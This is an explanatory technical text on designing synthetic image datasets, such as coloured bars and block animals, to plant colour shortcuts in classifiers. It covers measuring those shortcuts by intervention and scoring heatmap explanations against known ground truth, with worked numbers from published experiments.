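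The average of 52.0% also shows that a mean over several test sets can mislead. If the set with 10% agreement is one of the two training sets, colour is nearly useless overall, so the network should learn shape and score close to 75%. If that set is the test set, the network should score about 10%. The mean of 75, 75 and 10 is 53, so the 52.0% most likely comes from two scores near 75% and one near 10% rather than three scores near 52%.

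*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a control worth copying. It swaps the roles of the cues, so that colour is stable and the digit is unstable, and it includes networks that receive only the colour or only the grey digit. The original and swapped versions have identical statistics, so if a network does well on only one of them, the cause is how it processes colour and shape.

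The most recent figures come from Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, who varied the strength of the colour link in training. With colour and label agreeing in 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the training images, ordinary training scored 73.8%, 66.7%, 27.3% and 0.0% on shifted images. The sharp drop falls between 70% and 90%, as it should, because colour overtakes shape as a cue at 75%. (A score of zero also implies that the colours in that test were reversed completely. With 10% agreement, a network that followed colour would still have been right 10% of the time.)

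Pal and colleagues also found that a network can avoid the collapse. Their method converts each image into a short list of numbers and adds noise to those that correlate most strongly with the label. Even when colour perfectly predicted the label in training, the network scored 70.3% on the shifted images. Someone testing explanations could use this method to get two classifiers from the same images, one that uses colour and one that mostly doesn't.

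### What to expect from the coloured bars

Suppose we train on bars whose colour matches the label 90% of the time, with no label noise. Training could produce any of three simple classifiers: length-only, colour-only or mixed. The mixed classifier uses length for bars that are clearly short (under 20 pixels) or clearly long (over 30), and uses colour for the remaining third, which fall in between.

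If *w* is the share of bars that a classifier decides by colour, and *a* is the share of test bars with the matching colour, then

accuracy = 1 − *w*(1 − *a*)

as long as the classifier makes no errors in measuring length. This gives the following percentages:

| Test set | Colour matches label | Length only | Colour only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same colours, same link | 90% | 100 | 90 | 97 |
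| Colour randomised | 50% | 100 | 50 | 83 |
| Colour reversed | 10% | 100 | 10 | 70 |
| New palette, chosen by coin toss | no match defined | 100 at best | 50 | 83 to 100 |
| Grey | no match defined | 100 at best | 50 | 83 to 100 |

On the familiar colours, the three classifiers are only ten points apart, and a builder could easily mistake the colour-only classifier for a slightly undertrained one. On the reversed set, they are spread over 90 points. The reversed set is also the only one that distinguishes a classifier that consistently follows the wrong cue, which scores far below 50%, from one that guesses, which scores about 50%.

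How the mixed classifier treats red and green bars doesn't determine how it treats new or grey ones, so it has a range of possible scores on those. It may guess on the middle third of the bars and score 83%, or use length and score 100%. A classifier that uses familiar colours whenever it sees them can therefore still get a perfect score on a new palette.

Average accuracy hides other differences too. On the reversed set, the mixed classifier gets 10% of the medium-length bars right and all of the others. A classifier that used colour for a random third of all bars would have the same average of 70%, but a plot of accuracy against length distinguishes the two. On a new palette, the colour-only classifier calls every purple bar "long" and every blue bar "short", so its 50% accuracy may look like guessing. Counting its answers separately for each colour reveals the pattern.

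All five test sets should use the same list of rotations, thicknesses and lengths, with only the colours redrawn, so that differences in accuracy can't come from one set having more borderline bars than another.

### Hue and luminance

Making a new palette usually starts with shifting the hue. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette, 2024) treats hue as an angle, so a hue shift adds a fixed number of degrees and wraps around at 360. Red is at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, green at 120 and blue at 240. Because the scale wraps around, hues of 350 and 10 degrees are only 20 degrees apart.

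Some ways of rotating hue introduce colour errors. One shortcut treats red, green and blue (RGB) values as points in a cube and rotates them around the cube's grey diagonal. This moves some colours outside the cube, and the program has to replace them with the nearest valid colour. When Yang and colleagues rotated images by a fixed angle and back again in this way, the restored images differed from the originals by more than 7% on average, except when the rotation was a third of a turn, which only swaps the three channels. Rotating the hue value itself caused practically no error. A generator can do this easily because it can choose the hue before it calculates any RGB values.

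Even a correct rotation changes more than hue. Many programs describe colours by hue, saturation and value (HSV), where "value" is the largest of the three channels. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 1, but they differ greatly in luminance, the amount of light weighted by the eye's sensitivity. The standard formula for screens is

luminance = 0.2126 × red + 0.7152 × green + 0.0722 × blue

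with each channel measured as light output between 0 and 1. Yellow comes to 0.93, green to 0.72, red to 0.21 and blue to 0.07, so yellow is about thirteen times as bright as blue. The related HSL system doesn't help, although Yang and colleagues call its third coordinate luminance. That coordinate is the average of the largest and smallest channels, which is 0.5 for pure yellow and pure blue alike.

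A palette with equal luminance would keep the contrast with the black background constant, but pure blue can't get any brighter, so either every other colour has to be very dark or the blue has to include some white. Matching the luminance of pure red requires a pale blue with RGB values of about (108, 108, 255), which is over 40% less saturated than pure blue.

It is often easier to leave the palette alone and measure the effect of brightness separately. If the test bars are blue, the researcher can add a test set of dark red and dark green bars with the same luminance as the blue ones, roughly (158, 0, 0) and (0, 89, 0). A classifier that fails on these familiar but dim hues has a problem with brightness. The researcher can also vary brightness at random during training, independently of hue and label, so that the classifier has seen dim bars before.

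Equal luminance is defined for human eyes, but a network receives the stored channel values without that weighting, so colours that look equally bright to people may not be equally visible to the network. A classifier trained on grey images is therefore a useful addition. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) plots the accuracy of several networks, including one trained on grey images, as the hue of the test images rotates step by step. The grey-trained network can't use hue, so any dip in its curve must come from changes in brightness. For a new-palette test, rotating the hue in steps is also better than using a single pair of new colours, because it shows whether accuracy declines gradually or drops suddenly at a particular hue.

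### How networks respond to new pairings

The table of expected scores does not show which classifier training will produce. In *DiagViB-6*, Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021) tested this for six factors: position, hue, lightness, scale, shape and texture. Their generator draws a textured, coloured digit on a grey background. Each factor class covers a range of values, so "red" means any hue from 345 to 15 degrees. For each experiment they chose three classes per factor, linked two of the factors in 43,740 training images, and tested on 10,000 images with pairings that were absent or rare in training.

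When each digit shape had its own hue in training, a common 18-layer network recognised shape in 0% of the test images. Random guessing would have scored 33%, so the network was following hue every time. When 5% of the training images did not follow this pairing of shape and hue, its accuracy rose to 98%.

Label noise explains why this result differs from Colored MNIST, where the network follows colour even though 10 to 20% of the training images break the link. Shape is right only 75% of the time in Colored MNIST, so colour is the more reliable cue, whereas in DiagViB-6 shape is always right and hue is right 95% of the time. Someone who builds coloured bars with clean labels and a 90% colour link will therefore probably get a classifier that uses only length and has no colour bias for an explanation to find. To plant the shortcut, the link has to be perfect, or the labels need enough noise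 to make length less reliable than colour.

Exceptions helped much less when whole pairings stayed missing. Eulig and colleagues linked size perfectly to hue and then restored one, two and three of the six missing pairings. Accuracy for size on the pairings still missing rose from 1% to 19%, 42% and 53%. They also tried a mixed case in which, for example, the digit 2 was always blue while 3 and 4 appeared in both red and green. The 3s and 4s showed that colour doesn't determine shape, but the network hardly applied this to the 2s, and accuracy for shape was on average only 2 points higher than when every shape was linked to a colour.

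Position was an even stronger shortcut than hue because the network used it when predicting any of the other factors. This is another reason to remove any link between a bar's position and its length before adding a colour cue.

DiagViB-6 always has three hues in play, and the result might depend on that. In newer work, del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, varied the number of training colours from 8 to 216. Their images show three to ten spheres, cubes and cylinders. The network receives an image with a written description in which some words are missing, and has to fill them in, for instance the shape of the small red object. Some colours never occurred on cubes and others never on cylinders during training, while spheres came in every colour. The paper's supplement gives the accuracy on cubes and cylinders,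 in per cent:

| Training colours | Shape, familiar pairings | Shape, held-out pairings | Colour, held-out pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.6 | 0.6 | 50.5 |
| 27 | 96.9 | 1.5 | 67.5 |
| 64 | 96.9 | 48.5 | 73.0 |
| 125 | 96.1 | 81.8 | 67.0 |
| 216 | 96.3 | 90.0 | 77.9 |

With 8 colours, the network almost always misidentified an object's shape in held-out pairings of shape and colour. With 216 colours, it was nearly as accurate on held-out pairings as on familiar ones. Adding training images did not produce a similar improvement. With 8 colours, going from an eighth of the training data to all of it lowered accuracy on held-out pairings from 2.1% to 0.6%. With 216 colours, the network reached 81.0% using a quarter of the data.

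Del Río and colleagues expected that a network would find it hard to memorise which shapes go with each of 216 colours, and would instead learn to recognise shape separately from colour. They tested one version of this idea, that the larger task uses up the network's capacity, by varying network size. Contrary to that explanation, smaller networks did worse on held-out pairings. Accuracy on these pairings was higher when an object's colour revealed less about its shape in the training set (correlation −0.79), but extra colours helped even when this measure stayed about the same. Changing all hues in an image at random during training raised accuracy on held-out pairings from 48.5% to as much as 63.8% with 64 colours, but made practically no difference with 8.

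For the coloured bars, the strength of the colour shortcut therefore depends partly on the number of hues. Any network can learn a rule based on two hues. If the program assigned each of 200 hues to "long" or "short" at random, colour would predict the label just as well, but a network would probably learn length more easily. Results from a two-colour test may therefore exaggerate how much a classifier trained on images with many colours relies on colour.

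The shape and colour columns may differ because the network of del Río and colleagues cuts the image into small squares. A single square is enough to identify an object's colour, but the object's shape extends over several, which would make colour easier to learn separately.

### New values of a factor

Held-out pairings use familiar colours, so they don't show how a network handles colours it has never seen. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained more than 2,000 networks, using 17 approaches, to predict the factor values from images. The images came from dSprites, 3D Shapes, photographs of objects on a robot arm, and artificial portraits. They used about 30% of each dataset for training. The remaining images contained new pairings, values from gaps within the training range (interpolation),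 or values beyond its end (extrapolation).

They scored the networks with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a network that does no better than always predicting the average. R² dropped most on the robot-arm photographs. On the portraits and on 3D Shapes, where three of the six factors are hues, the networks did fairly well on new pairings and interpolation but poorly on extrapolation. Schott and colleagues suggest that the successes on 3D Shapes come from the floor, wall and object always being in about the same place, which lets a network read each colour from a fixed spot.

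When networks had to extrapolate, their predictions stayed within the training range and were closer to the training average than the true values were. Different networks also made similar errors. These results suggest that a classifier may treat a new colour as a familiar one.

However, extrapolation doesn't apply neatly to hue, because hue is circular. If the hues are numbered from 1 to 10 around the circle and training leaves out 9 and 10, the missing colours lie between 8 and 1, which are both in the training set. A network that has to output the hue's number may fail on 10 because it has never output a number that high, even if it can distinguish the colour. A classifier of long and short bars doesn't have to output the hue, so the poor extrapolation scores don't show that it would fail on the missing colours.

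A more relevant experiment moved only one factor at a time outside its training range and scored the others separately. The networks predicted the other factors, which stayed within their training ranges, nearly as well as in an ordinary test, but their scores varied much more. By analogy, a new hue should usually have little effect on how accurately a network predicts length.

### Why a drop in accuracy is ambiguous

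Suppose a classifier of bars scores 100% on new red and green bars and 75% on blue and purple ones. It may have relied on colour for half of the bars, so its answers on that half are now no better than chance. Or it may use only length, but the unfamiliar colours disrupt its measurement of length enough to reduce half of its answers to chance. An explanation that names length as the only cue would be wrong in the first case and right in the second, but the accuracy is the same in both.

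The disturbance is a real possibility. In their experiment with 8 colours, del Río and colleagues held out only pairings of colour and shape. Training included every combination of size and material, and the design did not make colour or shape a shortcut for either property. Yet on objects with a new pairing of colour and shape, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 91.2% for size and from 96.9% to 87.8% for material. With 27 colours, most of this loss disappeared.

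The reversed test set can distinguish between the two explanations if training included some exceptions to the colour link. Suppose colour and label agreed in 90% of the training images and agree in 10% of the reversed ones. A classifier that decides half of the bars by colour should score 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 55% on the reversed set. A classifier that measures length and errs only on unfamiliar colours should stay near 100%, because the training set included red and green bars of every length.

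This comparison is less conclusive when the link in training is perfect, because every reversed bar is then a new pairing. A score of 60% could again come from reliance on colour, disturbance, or both, and only a score far below 50% clearly indicates reliance on colour. For intermediate scores, the researcher has to redraw individual bars, changing one factor at a time, and record how the classifier's output changes.

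## Measuring which factors the trained classifier uses

A trained classifier may ignore a colour that predicts the label, or it may use a cue that the designer overlooked.

Scimeca and colleagues repeated their shortcut experiment on photographs of faces. In the training photographs, age, gender and ethnicity each predicted the label perfectly, and the networks reached 100% accuracy on new photographs where the same was true. The team then tested faces in which the three cues pointed to different labels. Predictions followed ethnicity most often, but none of the three cues could explain the 100% accuracy. The team suspects that the networks also used a cue that the dataset doesn't label.

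Different networks can also learn different things from the same images, so the factors each classifier uses must be measured separately. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained networks of several sizes on the same coloured digits, and colour tended to affect the largest network most. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, add that the random initial weights can make a difference.

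### Redrawing one factor at a time

With a generator, the measurement takes four steps:

1. Draw a large set of test images and save the complete list of factor values for each, including the noise.
2. Redraw every image with one factor changed.
3. Run both versions through the classifier and subtract one output from the other.
4. Average the differences, then return to step 2 for the next factor.

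Goyal and colleagues call this average the causal concept effect. For a property C that an image either has (1) or lacks (0), the definition is

effect of C = E[*f*(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[*f*(image) | do(C = 0)]

Here *f* is the classifier's output, E is the average over images, and do(C = 1) means that the generator sets C to 1 whatever the other factors are. Without the "do", the formula would compare images that happen to have the property with images that don't. If most red bars are long, that comparison gives a large difference even for a classifier that uses only length.

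Measuring the effect of a factor with many values requires a baseline value to compare the others against. For digits in 13 colours, Goyal and colleagues used each image's own colour as the baseline and averaged over the alternatives. When digit and colour were most tightly linked, the effect of colour was 0.094, nearly half the maximum of 0.2. The maximum is 0.2 because they averaged the change in probability over ten classes, and a complete switch from one digit to another changes the probabilities of only two.

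### The BARS experiment

Goyal and colleagues tested the measure on BARS, a set of images that each contain one red or green bar. The label is the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical, and colour is the suspected shortcut. They varied how often each colour appeared in each class, trained a small network on each version, and then swapped the colour of every test bar.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Causal concept effect | Difference without intervening | TCAV |
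|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | not reported | 1.0 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

When colour matched orientation in 90% of the images, the network still ignored colour. When it matched in 99%, swapping the colour changed the output by an average of 0.58 out of a possible 1. This agrees with the DiagViB-6 result, in which 5% exceptions were enough to make a network use shape instead of hue.

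The fourth column shows why the intervention is necessary. In the first row, a perfect classifier that ignores colour would call 60% of the red bars horizontal and 40% of the green ones, a difference of 0.20. The reported 0.21 therefore reflects the dataset and not the network. In the 99% row, the same calculation gives 0.98, so the reported 1.00 doesn't show whether the network used colour.

TCAV, the standard concept method, gave colour the highest possible score both for the network that ignored colour and for one that relied on it. Even at 60%, the score was 0.76, where 0.5 is neutral. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and label probably distorted the scores. For example, if most of the example images for "red" show horizontal bars, the direction TCAV finds will partly represent "horizontal", which the network uses.

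The experiment also shows why a generator is useful. For datasets without one, Goyal and colleagues trained a second network to produce the altered images. On the 99% version of BARS, one way of using this network gave an effect of 0.59, almost exactly right, but another gave 0.30.

If the classifier does not use the planted colour, the dataset's builder can also make the intended task harder. Goyal and colleagues pasted an object into photographs of rooms and found that networks did not use the object if the two kinds of room were easy to tell apart. They therefore chose bathrooms and showers, and the object had an effect of 0.13 even when it appeared in 60% of one class and 40% of the other. For the coloured bars, the builder could make the task harder by setting more of the bar lengths close to the cut-off.

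### Two4Two and its three measures

Two4Two, the dataset of abstract block animals, has more factors than BARS, and its classifier uses several of them. Sixt and colleagues designed it to study whether people can find such biases. *two4two Image Dataset Generator*, the page for the program that draws the animals, also offers 300,000 finished images with their factor values.

Each animal has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs stays extended, while the other slides along the spine from 0 (inward) to 1 (outward). An animal with inward legs is a "Peeky" and one with outward legs is a "Stretchy", but the two ranges overlap. Between 0.48 and 0.52, both species are equally likely.

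Sixt and colleagues also linked block shape and colour to the species. Peekies with clearly inward legs have mostly cubic blocks, and Stretchies with clearly outward legs have mostly round ones. Where the leg positions of the two species overlap, block shape is random, so it adds no information beyond the legs. Colour does add information there, because Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. This link to colour weakens as the legs become easier to judge. Background colour, position and posture are unrelated to the species.

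The network's accuracy of 96.7% is weak evidence of whether it used colour, because a classifier that uses only the legs can be right about 96% of the time. This estimate assumes that leg positions are spread evenly over each species' range, which puts about 8% of the animals where the ranges overlap.

Sixt and colleagues redrew the animals with one factor changed and calculated three measures. Prediction flips are the percentage of animals for which the predicted species changed. The other two measures use the logit, the network's raw score, which is positive for one species, negative for the other and zero when the network is undecided. The median logit change is the median size of the change in this score, ignoring its direction. R² is the share of the variation in logit changes explained by a straight line fitted to predict them from the change in the factor.

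| Factor | Prediction flips | Median logit change | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.886 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.523 | 0.006 |
| Left-right rotation | 3.5% | 0.669 | 0.001 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.605 | 0.000 |

The legs matter most by every measure. If the new leg position is random, about half of the redrawn animals stay in the same species, so even a network that used only the legs would flip only about 50% of its predictions. The 41.7% measured for the legs is close to that. Colour comes second, although it helps only with the ambiguous animals.

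The apparent importance of block shape depends on the measure. Rotation and bending produce a larger median logit change than shape does, even though neither is linked to the species. Only R² clearly separates shape from the irrelevant factors.

Background colour can flip predictions because any change to the image moves the logit a little. Lowering the logit by 0.523 reduces a probability of 99% to about 98%, which leaves the prediction the same. But an animal with ambiguous legs may have a logit of 0.3, and the same reduction can push it below zero and change the prediction. For another animal, the same background change moves the logit the other way. Because the logit goes up as often as down, a straight line can't predict the changes, and R² is close to zero. The network is sensitive to the background but doesn't use it as evidence for either species.

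Varying the irrelevant factors gives a baseline for how much the output changes when a factor carries no information. Varying a suspected shortcut should change the output clearly more than that.

### Removing parts and looking up images

A researcher can sometimes remove a factor instead of changing it. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth invented 50 bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To measure the beak's importance, they drew the same bird without it and checked how far the classifier's score for that species dropped. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues have extended this method to black-and-white images, tables and time series.

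A beakless bird might confuse a classifier simply because it looks strange, so Hesse and colleagues included birds with missing parts among the 50,000 training images. When a bird without a beak could belong to several species, all of them are labelled as equally correct. Any drop in the classifier's score when a beak is removed should then reflect the missing beak rather than the strangeness of the image.

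Removal is less useful for testing whether the classifier uses colour. Removing a pink wing also removes its shape, so a researcher who wants to know whether the pink mattered has to redraw the wing in another colour. Nor can a researcher make a coloured bar colourless, because grey is also a colour.

*Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* intervenes on a factor by looking up the altered image instead of rendering a new one, which is possible because 3D Shapes contains every combination of its factors. The paper explains why the classifier assigned one image to the wrong type. For every value of every factor, the method produced 100 altered versions and averaged the classifier's scores. Only changing the floor's hue corrected the error. On a scale from 0 to 1, floor hues between 0.2 and 0.4 gave the wrong type, and hues between 0.6 and 0.9 gave the right one. The wall's hue also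 correlated with the type in this dataset, but changing it did not correct the error.

Brightness in this dataset depends on the hues of the floor and wall, so the method draws a new brightness whenever it intervenes on the floor hue. The result therefore combines the effects of hue and brightness. That is reasonable for predicting what would happen in this dataset, but an answer key for checking colour explanations should keep brightness fixed.

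### Old colours and new colours

Redrawing can also show which factors a classifier uses when its scores leave this unclear. For example, two hypothetical classifiers both score nearly 100% on red and green bars but 75% on blue and purple ones. Both were trained on bars whose colour matched the label 99% of the time, so their training data included a few short red bars and long green ones. Half of all bars are thin.

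- The colour user judges thick bars by length and thin bars by colour. It calls thin red bars "long" and thin green ones "short", and it treats purple like red and blue like green.
- The misreader judges all red and green bars by length. It can't measure thin bars in the new colours and calls every one of them "short".

If the output is 1 for "long" and 0 for "short", the interventions give these results:

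| Intervention | Measure | Colour user | Misreader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green to red | average change | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue to purple | average change | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red or green to blue or purple, by coin toss | answers that flip | 25% | 25% |
| Short to long, in red and green | average change | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Short to long, in blue and purple | average change | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Moving bars from the old palette to the new one flips a quarter of the answers for both classifiers, so this test doesn't distinguish them any better than accuracy does. Swapping colours within the old palette shows that only the colour user learned the shortcut. Changing the length of the bars reveals the misreader's problem, because it has half as much effect on that classifier's answers in the new colours as in the old ones.

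Swapping colours within the new palette tests whether the classifier uses colour there, which is a separate question from whether it learned the shortcut. Imagine a third classifier that judges thin red and green bars by colour but guesses on thin blue and purple ones. It has learned the shortcut, but it also scores 75% on the new palette, and changing blue to purple has no average effect on its output. For a thin purple bar, an explanation that names purple as evidence for "long" is faithful to the classifier that uses colour but not to this one. A test of explanations under colour shift therefore needs a separate record for each palette of which factors the classifier uses.

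A real network's outputs are less clear-cut, and the same network may both rely on colour and misread length. The five measurements still help because they measure the size of each problem.

### Interactions between factors

A factor's average effect can be zero even when the classifier depends strongly on it. Suppose a classifier answers "long" for thick red bars and thin green ones, and "short" for all others. Turning a green bar red always changes the answer, but half of the changes go each way, so the average effect of colour and its R² are both zero. Averaging separately for thick and thin bars shows the interaction, since the effect of red is +1 for thick bars and −1 for thin ones. In Two4Two, changing the background also flipped some answers although its R² was near zero, so R² alone can't rule out that the network used the background in combination with another factor.

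Researchers handle interactions differently when they define importance. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, use a generator called ToyBrains, which draws small images from sixteen attributes. They define the true importance of a factor as

Var(E[output | do(factor)]) / Var(output)

To calculate this, they set the factor to each of its values in turn, average the output over all other factors, and measure how much these averages vary. They point out that this formula doesn't credit any single factor with variation from interactions. In the example above, colour and thickness would each get zero, even though the two together determine every answer.

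Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, discuss the total index, which includes interactions:

½ × E[(*f*(image with the factor redrawn) − *f*(image))²]

If the program picks a new colour at random, half of the bars change colour, and each change moves the output by 1. The total index is ½ × ½ = ¼, which equals the output's entire variance. Thickness gets the same value, so total indices can add up to more than 100% of the variance. Reporting both measures makes sense because a large gap between them indicates an interaction.

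Part removal can similarly miss parts that the network uses. If a network can recognise a bird by either its beak or its tail, removing just one may change nothing, and both will seem unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which the real model may not do. Removing both parts at once would show that either is enough, but the number of pairs to test grows quickly with the number of parts.

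### The choice of comparison value

The measured effect of colour also depends on which colours the researcher compares. A network may treat red and orange alike but respond strongly to green. *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025) gives the example of an age classifier applied to a young person with brown hair. The predicted age may rise as the hair turns grey. Once the hair is white, the classifier may treat it as bleached and predict a young person again, so comparing only brown with white would miss the effect.

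One way to measure how much a classifier uses a property is to change that property in many small steps and average the size of the change in output per step. A test of this method used three networks, one trained on dark-furred cats and light-furred dogs, one on the reverse, and one on ordinary photographs. The two biased networks were right 93 to 94% of the time on images with their own bias and only 46 to 48% on images with the opposite one. But when an image-editing program gradually changed the fur colour, the average change per step was 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one, even though the predicted class changed only for the biased networks.

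Penzel and Denzler also tested whether each effect could be due to chance by randomly reassigning the outputs to the steps 10,000 times. All the effects were statistically significant, including those of the background, which were at least 16 times smaller than those of fur colour. A plot of the output against the property is more useful here than the average step or the significance test, neither of which identifies the shortcut. For the coloured bars, the plot should cover the whole colour circle.

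### Images outside the training range

An intervention can produce an image unlike anything in the training data. Borgonovo and colleagues describe the same problem in tabular data, where shuffling one column can create a row that describes a child as retired. The model then has to extrapolate, which *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) identifies as a major source of error in importance scores. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a model's random initial weights can influence its output on such inputs.

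The problem affects coloured bars when colour and length are perfectly linked in training. Suppose a network measures length but is completely unsure, with an output of 0.5, whenever it sees an unfamiliar pair of colour and length. Turning a long red bar green lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, and turning a short green bar red raises it from 0 to 0.5. The average effect of red is therefore 0.5, the same as for a network that judges half of the bars by colour.

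Borgonovo and colleagues recommend changing a factor only to values that are plausible given the others. This works against the purpose of a shortcut test. If colour and length are perfectly linked, red is the only plausible colour for a long bar, so colour would get an importance of zero even if the classifier used nothing else. Changing each factor independently of the others is better here because, as Borgonovo and colleagues note, the total index is then zero only if the model doesn't depend on the factor.

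A better remedy is to include altered images in training, as Hesse and colleagues did with their incomplete birds. For coloured bars, it may be enough to make 1% of the training images exceptions, and in BARS the network still had a strong colour shortcut after this. The remedy can't be used to test a new palette, because training on the colours would mean they were no longer new.

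## Scoring heatmap explanations when the cue is a colour

An intervention gives a number for each factor, such as 0.5 for colour and 0.5 for length, while a heatmap gives a number for each pixel without linking it to a factor. To compare the two, researchers mark the region where the important factor is visible and measure how well the heatmap matches it. For a bar, that region is the whole bar, whichever of its factors the classifier uses.

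### Scores for one small heatmap

Take a red bar four pixels long and one pixel thick, near the middle of a black image of 8 by 8 pixels. Suppose an explanation method gives the pixels in the bar's row these scores, with the bar between the vertical lines, and gives all other pixels zero:

0  3  |  5  2  2  5  |  3  0

The mass share is the fraction of all importance that lies inside the true region, ignoring plus and minus signs. Here it is 14/20 = 70%. The rank share is the fraction of the highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the region, counting as many pixels as the region contains. The region here has four pixels, and two of the four highest scores (5, 5, 3 and 3) are inside it, so the rank share is 50%.

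Overlap, or intersection over union, needs a threshold. If we keep the pixels with at least half of the maximum score, four remain, and two of them are on the bar. The kept pixels and the bar together cover six pixels, so the overlap is 2/6, or 33%. With a threshold of 40% of the maximum, the overlap doubles to 67%, although the heatmap is the same.

The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to spread the importance evenly over the region. In the example, 15% of the importance has to move two pixels inwards from each side, so the work is 2 × 0.15 × 2 = 0.6 pixels. Dividing this by 9.9, the largest distance between two pixels, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 0.94.

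The table compares this heatmap with two others. Where pixels tie, the rank share assumes a random order.

| Score | Example | All importance on the bar's left end | Equal importance everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass share | 70% | 100% | 6% |
| Rank share | 50% | 29% | 6% |
| Overlap, threshold at half the maximum | 33% | 25% | 6% |
| Earth mover's score | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, prefer the mass and rank shares to overlap, because overlap favours heatmaps that cover the whole object, while a classifier may need only part of it. The middle column shows an extreme case. A classifier that uses only colour could get all it needs from one end of the bar, and only the mass share gives a full score to a heatmap that highlights only that end.

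The earth mover's score can mislead: in the last column, it is 0.76 for a heatmap with no information in it. All of these scores need a comparison with blind maps, which are made without the classifier. The full-size coloured bars cover 20 to 240 of 4,096 pixels, so a flat map has a mass share of 0.5% to 5.9%, and bigger bars raise the mass share slightly by themselves.

The black background of the coloured bars causes a worse problem. Integrated Gradients averages a pixel's gradient over a series of images that fade from the reference to the picture, then multiplies the average by the pixel's difference from the reference. With the usual black reference, that difference is zero for every background pixel, so all the importance falls on the bar and the mass share is 100% even for a network with random weights. Adding faint random noise to the background prevents this, and scoring an untrained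 network alongside the trained one shows whether the problem remains.

### The right place without the right factor

Even a score that works properly can't show whether a network relied on a bar's colour or its length. The CLEVR-XAI dataset has a similar limit. Networks tested on it answer questions about pictures of several objects, and the ground-truth region is the object the question is about. "What colour is the small metal object?" and "What shape is the small metal object?" therefore have the same region, so a given heatmap gets the same score for either question, whether or not the network has confused colour with shape.

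The pattern of importance within the bar may hint at whether the classifier uses length or colour. In the small example the ends score highest. A classifier that measures length might produce this pattern, but so might one that detects colour near the ends, where the contrast with the background is strongest.

Gradient methods calculate three values per pixel, one for each colour channel, but heatmaps usually show only their average or the sum of their absolute values. If a classifier treats red as evidence for "long" and green as evidence for "short", its gradient on the bar should be positive in the red channel and negative in the green one. If a classifier measures length, extra light just beyond the bar's end should raise the score for "long" in either channel. Merging the channels discards this difference. Integrated Gradients with a black reference loses it before the channels are merged,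 because the green and blue values of a pure red bar equal the reference and so get zero importance for any classifier.

Occlusion, which covers part of the image and records how the output changes, is biased towards length over colour. Covering the end of a red bar with a black square shortens the bar, which can change the output of a classifier that measures length. Most of the bar is still red, so the output of a classifier that uses only colour may not change wherever the square is placed. The heatmap can then be nearly blank even though colour determines every answer. A green square would test colour better than a black one, but a small green square still leaves most of the bar red.

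A dataset builder can test whether heatmaps contain usable information about which factor a network uses. The generator makes it easy to train, for example, twenty networks that use colour and twenty that use length, and to confirm by intervention that they do. If a simple classifier can't learn to sort their heatmaps into the two groups, a person has little reason to infer a factor from them.

### Tests that give each cue its own place

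Most published tests avoid the problem by separating the possible cues in space. CLEVR-XAI has 10,000 rendered images with three to ten objects in eight colours, two materials, two sizes and three shapes, on a plain grey surface. Of its questions, 39,761 are about a single object, and another 100,000 are more complex and may involve several objects. The objects often stand close together or hide one another, which makes it harder for a network to recognise a shape from the empty space around it. Arras and colleagues compared ten explanation methods on these images, and some of their results contradicted earlier comparisons. The design doesn't mask or alter the images, so the network sees only images like those it was trained on. Its weakness is the assumption that a network that answers correctly must be using the object in question.

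In an older dataset of artificial flowers, the class depends mainly on the colour of the petals or of the stem. A heatmap can show which part matters, but not that the part's colour matters rather than its shape.

Before scoring any heatmaps in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) checked what their networks used. Their framework, SMERF, draws white objects (a letter A or B, a large box and a small box) on black images of 64 by 64 pixels. The label follows one of seven rules. A simple rule depends on only one object, for example "1 if the large box is present". In a more complex rule, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter if it isn't. The team generated images with every relevant combination of objects and confirmed that the network's answers followed the rule on all of them.

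SMERF counts a heatmap as successful if more than half of its importance lies on the objects that matter. With simple rules, most methods met this threshold on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation did not. Adding irrelevant objects to the image lowered the scores even though the rule stayed the same. With complex rules, almost no method succeeded for all combinations of objects. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a user could not have told which rule the network followed.

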